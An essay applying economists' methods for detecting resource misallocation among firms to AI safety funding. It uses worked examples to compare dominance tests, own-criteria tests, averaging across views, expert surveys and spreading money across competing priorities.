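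Suppose a funder spends $90m on technical research and $10m on public advocacy, and doubling the money for either always adds a fixed amount of good. If doubling research funding adds nine times as much good as doubling advocacy funding, the 9-to-1 split is ideal. A critic who thinks the two doublings add equal good would split the money equally. By the critic's standard, the last dollar for advocacy under the funder's split does nine times as much good as the last dollar for research. The funder and the critic are judging the same list of grants, and almost any other list would also be ideal by some standard.

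How much a finding of misallocation should count against a funder depends on how much the observer already trusted the critic's standard. Suppose an observer is 80% sure that the funder allocates well and, independently, 50% sure that the standard is right, and that the test will find misallocation unless both are true. If the test finds misallocation, the observer's confidence should fall to 67% in the funder and 17% in the standard, so the result counts mainly against the standard. An observer who began 50% sure of the funder and 90% sure of the standard should mainly lose confidence in the funder, ending up 9% sure of the funder and 82% sure of the standard.

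### How economists infer misallocation among firms

Economists have faced this problem in manufacturing, where output at least has a price. Their usual method comes from Hsieh and Klenow (2008), *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, where TFP (total factor productivity) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In their example, two firms have identical technology, but one has political connections and can borrow cheaply from a state bank. Each firm invests until its last machine earns just enough to cover the interest. The connected firm's last machine therefore earns less, so moving capital to the other firm would raise total output.

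Company accounts don't show how much revenue a plant's last machine added, so Hsieh and Klenow inferred it with a model. They assumed that plants in an industry use the same kind of technology and that demand for every plant's product responds to price in the same way. Under these assumptions, a plant that is twice as productive as its neighbour has half the unit cost and charges half the price, so both earn the same revenue per unit of input. Hsieh and Klenow attribute any difference in revenue per unit of input between plants to a distortion, such as a subsidy or a legal limit on size.

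In India, a plant at the 75th percentile earned 2.2 times as much per unit of input as one at the 25th. The ratio was 2.3 in China and 1.7 in the United States. Because even American industry seemed to have large gains available, Hsieh and Klenow suspected errors in the data and the model, so they used the United States as a benchmark. Their main estimates are that reducing the gaps between plants to the American level would yield gains of 30 to 50% in China and 40 to 60% in India.

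This benchmark partly avoids the need for an agreed optimum because it compares two real economies, but it works only if the errors are about as large in both. The estimates also depend heavily on how easily customers switch between products. When Hsieh and Klenow raised the elasticity that measures this from 3 to 5, using the same plants and accounts, the estimated gain from removing all the gaps rose from 87% to 184% for China in 2005 and from 128% to 230% for India in 1994.

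### Errors, wrong models and slow adjustment

Some of the gaps come from bad records, and *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (Bils, Klenow and Ruane, 2020) provides a way to estimate how much. Suppose a plant's true revenue is $100m, but its accounts always show $50m too much. If its inputs and true revenue both grow by 10%, its recorded revenue rises only from $150m to $160m, or 6.7%. So a plant that looks unusually productive but whose recorded revenue responds weakly to extra inputs is probably mismeasured.

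Correcting for measurement error reduced the estimated potential gains from reallocation by 20% in India and 60% in the United States. Without the correction, American manufacturing seemed to have become less efficient than Indian manufacturing by 2013, but the corrected estimates show it was more efficient in all years but one. The method can't detect errors that grow in proportion to a plant's size, so the actual measurement error may be larger.

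Even with accurate records, Hsieh and Klenow's method can find misallocation where there is none if its model is wrong. Suppose two firms sell the same product for $10 a unit, and each extra unit costs more to make than the last. The first firm makes eight units, at costs that rise steadily from $2 to $10 and average $6. The second makes four, at costs that rise from $6 to $10 and average $8. The first earns $1.67 per dollar of inputs and the second $1.25, so the method would class the first firm as too small. But both firms' last units cost $10, so moving production between them would gain nothing.

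Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson (2018), in *Misallocation Measures*, tested the model with unusually detailed data that record prices and quantities separately. The model implies that a plant that is 1% more productive charges 1% less. This didn't hold in any of the 11 product markets they examined, because more productive plants passed only part of their cost advantage on to customers.

The test used by Haltiwanger and colleagues has the same weakness as the tests they criticise. They explain in a footnote that nobody observes distortions directly, so they had to test a joint hypothesis that the model is right about prices and that distortions are unrelated to a firm's costs and demand. If regulators burden large, efficient firms more heavily, for example, prices could depart from the predicted pattern even though the model is right about costs and demand. If researchers allow any relationship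 between distortions and productivity, infinitely many combinations of the two will fit the same data.

Both teams found that plants with high revenue per unit of input were less likely to close, but they interpreted this differently. Hsieh and Klenow took it as reassurance that their measure captures real profitability and isn't mostly noise. Haltiwanger and colleagues took it as a sign that the measure doesn't behave like a distortion, since a real burden should make a business more likely to close. When Haltiwanger and colleagues controlled for productivity and demand, plants with high revenue per unit of input were more likely to close, so the measure seems to contain some real distortion along with much else.

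A third objection is that firms can't adjust instantly. A firm that buys machines and then loses customers has too much capital for a while, but selling the machines might cost more than keeping them. *Dynamic Inputs and Resource (Mis)Allocation* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2014) modelled firms that face such costs and have to wait before new capital is ready to use. In data from 40 countries, returns to capital were more unequal in some industries and countries than in others, and differences in how much firms' productivity fluctuated explained 80 to 90% of that variation. An allocation that looks inefficient at one moment may therefore be efficient over time.

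*The Sources of Capital Misallocation* (David and Venkateswaran, 2019) found a smaller role for adjustment costs. Together with uncertainty, they explained only a modest part of the spread among Chinese manufacturers, and other factors accounted for most of it even among large American firms. The findings don't directly conflict, because Asker and his coauthors mainly explained why the spread is wider in some places than in others. But slow adjustment evidently can't explain every gap.

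### What carries over to AI safety

Measurement error is a bigger problem in AI safety than in manufacturing. Bils and his coauthors could compare a plant's recorded revenue with its later growth, but a grantmaker who doubles a grant usually has no separate record of output to check the original estimate against.

The example of the two firms with rising costs applies fully to AI safety, since a research team that achieved a great deal per dollar with its last grant may have little use for another. The assumptions about how prices respond to productivity don't apply, because most safety research isn't sold, but the lack of prices makes misallocation even harder to show. Hsieh and Klenow could use prices as a common unit for the output of different plants, and changing one assumption still roughly doubled their estimates. In AI safety, the observer also has to choose a unit for comparing the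 output of different teams.

Some apparent misallocation may also reflect the difficulty of changing past decisions. A funder that approved a three-year grant in 2024 might prefer a different topic now, but cancelling the grant would break up a team and make other researchers wary of the funder's promises. Because AI changes quickly, even an excellent funder will have some grants it wouldn't make again. Cross-country studies of misallocation can use the United States as a benchmark, but a similar benchmark for AI safety would be hard to find because it would require another field of philanthropy that recorded the value of its projects in the same way.

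### Two views and four projects

We can criticise some allocations without knowing which is best. Suppose two funders have $1m each, four projects cost $1m each, and people disagree about how much good the projects would do.

| Project | Value by view 1 | Value by view 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 10 |
| R | 7 | 7 |
| S | 3 | 3 |

The funders can afford any two projects, which gives six possible pairs.

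| Pair funded | Total by view 1 | Total by view 2 | A pair that is better by both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 12 | 12 | None |
| P and R | 17 | 9 | None |
| Q and R | 9 | 17 | None |
| P and S | 13 | 5 | P and R |
| Q and S | 5 | 13 | Q and R |
| R and S | 10 | 10 | P and Q |

Someone with view 1 would choose P and R, and someone with view 2 would choose Q and R. Neither would choose P and Q, but no other pair is better by both views. By either view, though, funding P and Q would do 2 more units of good than funding R and S. People who hold these views can therefore agree that funding R and S is a mistake while disagreeing about the best pair.

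They can also agree that nobody should fund S, even though neither view ranks it last, because every pair that includes S is worse by both views than some other pair. But starting from R and S, replacing only one project never raises the total by both views. Replacing S with P, for example, raises the total by view 1 from 10 to 17 but lowers it by view 2 from 10 to 9. An observer who checked grants one at a time would miss the improvement from replacing both.

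The dominance test generalises this example. An allocation fails the test if another feasible allocation is better by every view in dispute. This resembles Klenow's definition of misallocation, in which someone could gain without anyone losing, but the test compares views instead of people. An allocation can therefore fail even if the better one would give some grantees less money.

The own-criteria test measures a funder's choices only against that funder's declared view. Suppose the first funder holds view 1 and funds R, while the second funds S. The first funder fails the test because, by its own estimates, funding P instead would have raised the total from 10 to 13. A critic can point this out without accepting view 1.

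A field can pass one test and fail the other. If the first funder holds view 1 but funds Q while the second funds R, the total of 9/17 passes the dominance test although the first funder has ignored its own criteria. The opposite can happen if S is as good as R, with a value of 7 by both views. Each funder follows its own criteria by backing its favourite, whatever the other does, because it values that project at 10 and R or S at 7. Together they fund P and Q, for a total of 12/12, although both would gain from a deal to fund R and S, for 14/14.

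A dominance test also depends on which alternatives the observer considers. If the same four projects come up every year, the funders could support P and R one year and Q and R the next. That gives 26/26 over two years, compared with 24/24 for choosing P and Q twice. So choosing P and Q passes the test if the funders can't commit to next year's choice, and fails if they can.

### Applying the two tests

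Unequal funding bars fail the dominance test only if both funders' estimates show the gap. The funders could check this by scoring each other's last grants. A funder fails the own-criteria test if it passes over a project that it rates above its own weakest grant, though it could still say afterwards that it was protecting its reputation. The test is therefore much stricter if the funder writes down its criteria, and roughly how much each one counts, before it sees the applications. If the criteria are published, applicants may chase a target such as the number of meetings they hold with politicians, but a funder can keep the right to overrule its scores as long as it records why.

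People who expect slow progress in AI can defend a large reserve, so it is hard to show that idle money is a mistake under every view. A pointless delay in funding a project is easier to criticise. If money earns 5% interest, a year's delay that improves neither the project nor the decision makes sense only to someone more than 95% sure that money will still matter a year later, and most people who support urgent work on AI safety are presumably less sure than that. Such a delay also fails the own-criteria test if the funder itself considers the work urgent and had the staff time to approve it sooner.

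For marginal grants, the dominance test works best within one type of work. Suppose people value a project by multiplying the importance of its topic by the quality of the team. They may disagree about how important it is to study models' internals, but everyone who gives the topic some positive importance will prefer the better of two equally expensive teams. If a funder rejected the better team and funded the worse one, both tests could show a mistake. Comparing a technical project with an advocacy project again depends on how important people think each topic is. Comparisons within a topic also fail if some people think the topic is harmful, since they would rather fund the less capable team.

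Misallocation is clear when a fellowship place with funding and an available mentor stays empty while someone without a position is on another programme's waitlist and could fill it. Filling the place would be an improvement on any view that values the training. It is harder to show that replacing one fellow with another would be an improvement. An employer fails by its own criteria if it rejects people it rated above those it hired and has no other reason to reject them.

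Duplicated work fails the dominance test if two teams could divide the same experiments between them and everyone who values the experiments would prefer that, even after accounting for the loss of an independent check. To apply the own-criteria test, an observer could look at the reasons a funder gave for its grants to the two teams. If the funder justified both grants by saying that nobody else was doing the work, it was wrong about at least one of them, unless it changed its reasons when it learned of the overlap.

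### A useless field can pass

These tests may seem far too easy to pass, because the whole field could spend its money on useless work without failing either one. Suppose views 1 and 2 are both wrong, and P, Q, R and S all do nothing. A critic has found a fifth project that is really worth 20 units but is worthless by both views. Replacing Q with the fifth project would lower the total from 12 to 10 by view 1 and from 12 to 2 by view 2, so funding P and Q passes the dominance test. Both funders also pass the own-criteria test, because they sincerely prefer the projects they fund.

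More disagreement makes the dominance test weaker. If a proposed change has a 50% chance of looking better by each of several unrelated views, it will look better by both of two views 25% of the time, by all of five views 3% of the time and by all of ten views 0.1% of the time. One person with an unusual view who values S at 100 can prevent the test from rejecting any pair that contains S. The test therefore favours whatever funders already do, since each existing grant usually has at least one defender.

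An observer can strengthen the test by excluding views that seem unreasonable, but choosing which to exclude requires a judgement about what is true or valuable. The own-criteria test has a similar weakness, because a funder with vague or undemanding criteria will rarely fail it. Stating an ambitious standard and missing it may even hurt a funder's reputation more than stating none.

Passing a test that doesn't assume a best allocation is very weak evidence that money is well spent. A failure is more informative, because even people who reject the critic's priorities have to take it seriously.

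### When a stronger test repeats the critic's priorities

A stronger test would have to find fault with allocations P and Q. Suppose a critic proposes replacing Q with R, which gains 5 units according to view 1 but loses 3 according to view 2. Calling this change an improvement means giving view 1 enough weight for the gain to exceed the loss. If view 1 has weight w and view 2 has weight 1 − w, the change is an improvement when 5w > 3(1 − w), or w > 3/8.

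A critic with view 1 can make this sound like a finding about efficiency by reporting only that R does 3.5 times as much good per dollar as Q. A critic with view 2 can say the same about R and P. Both are reporting their own estimates, so a funder who has already heard those estimates learns nothing new. Similarly, if a field employs three policy researchers for every political advocate, people who think politicians already have enough good ideas will see the ratio as backwards, while people who think the ideas aren't ready will see it as reasonable.

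This argument works against critics who hide their assumptions, but some stronger tests are still informative. The critic in the example needs a weight of only 3/8 on view 1, so someone who thinks view 2 is somewhat more likely to be right can still accept the proposal. Critics could report this break-even weight alongside their conclusion, because a proposal that helps whenever view 1 has at least a 5% chance of being right deserves more attention than one that needs a 95% chance.

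Views about the best allocation include factual beliefs, some better supported than others, so a funder can't defend a grant just by pointing out that somebody believes in it. It is hard to compare these views without implicitly assuming that one of them is correct.

### Averaging, surveys and evidence

One way to combine the views is to average their scores, weighting each view by the probability that it is right. With equal weights, funding P and R scores 13, as does funding Q and R, while funding P and Q scores 12. Funding P and Q never scores highest, whatever the weights, because one of the other two pairs always scores at least 13. Averaging is therefore stricter than the dominance test, which does not rule out funding P and Q.

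Averaging makes sense when people share a goal and disagree about facts. If both views measure the reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe, their numbers have the same unit. The units differ if view 1 counts lives saved and view 2 counts the welfare of AI systems. Multiplying all the view 2 values by ten would then leave the rankings within that view unchanged, but an equally weighted average would favour Q and R by a wide margin. An observer could rescale each view so that its best pair scores 1 and its worst 0, but some people would reject the choice to treat the two views equally.

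Expert surveys could supply the weights, but the result depends on who counts as an expert. Suppose thoughtful people outside the field are evenly divided between the two views, while funders who hold view 1 pay for three quarters of the training places and the people they train adopt that view. A survey of researchers would then give view 1 a weight of 75%. This would seem to confirm the funders' priorities, but it would mostly reflect their past spending. Including people who don't depend on the same funders would reduce this problem, though they may know less about the work.

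Surveys are more useful if they ask about separate facts. Instead of saying how much money advocacy deserves, experts could estimate how likely an advocacy campaign is to change a law and how much the law would reduce risk. The answers would show where two funders disagree. If they disagree about only one probability, they could look for evidence about it.

Evidence can sometimes settle a disagreement like this. In the earlier example, funder A thought advocacy projects succeed 10% of the time, and funder B thought 30%. Suppose someone pays for 20 similar, independent projects. Each success is three times as likely if B is right, and each failure is about 0.78 times as likely. If six succeed, the evidence favours B by about 22 to 1, and someone who began undecided should be about 96% confident in B's estimate. If two succeed, the evidence favours A by about 10 to 1.

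Such a result wouldn't prove that the losing funder had misallocated money in the past, because the evidence wasn't available then, but it would strengthen the own-criteria test from then on. If A had published its 10% estimate and refused to reconsider after six successes, it would have little defence. The funders would need to agree beforehand on what counts as success, since a campaign may change a law that turns out to do nothing. Some disputes won't be settled before funders have to decide. Nobody may know whether a safety method prevents a catastrophe until it is too late to fund another method, and no experiment will show how much the welfare of AI systems should count.

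### Spreading money across views

A donor who can't settle a dispute can deliberately fund several views. In the example, allocating $1m according to each view funds P and Q, which yields 12 units whichever view is right. Funding P and R yields 17 if view 1 is right and 9 if view 2 is right. If the views get equal weight, splitting the money lowers the average result by 1 unit and raises the worst result from 9 to 12. A donor who fears the worst case may gladly accept that trade, but one who wants only to maximise expected good has no reason to.

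Diminishing returns give a better reason to spread money across approaches. Suppose exactly one of two approaches can work, and doubling the money for the right one always adds the same amount of good. A donor who gives the first approach a 60% chance of being right should put 60% of the budget into it and 40% into the other. This split maximises expected good even if the donor isn't averse to risk. If returns didn't diminish, the donor should put the whole budget into the first approach. People who complain that a funder has spread its money too thinly therefore need to show how quickly returns diminish, as well as which approach is more promising.

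Giving each view its own budget can still waste money, as in the version of the example where R and S are each worth 7 under either view. Regular negotiation between the people who control the budgets could prevent this. They would also have to decide who gets a budget. Equal shares for every view would reward people for splitting one view into several, and shares based on existing support would leave new ideas underfunded.

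Spreading funding can also produce evidence that nobody would otherwise have. If every funder shares A's belief that advocacy succeeds only 10% of the time, none of them will fund the 20 projects that could prove A wrong.
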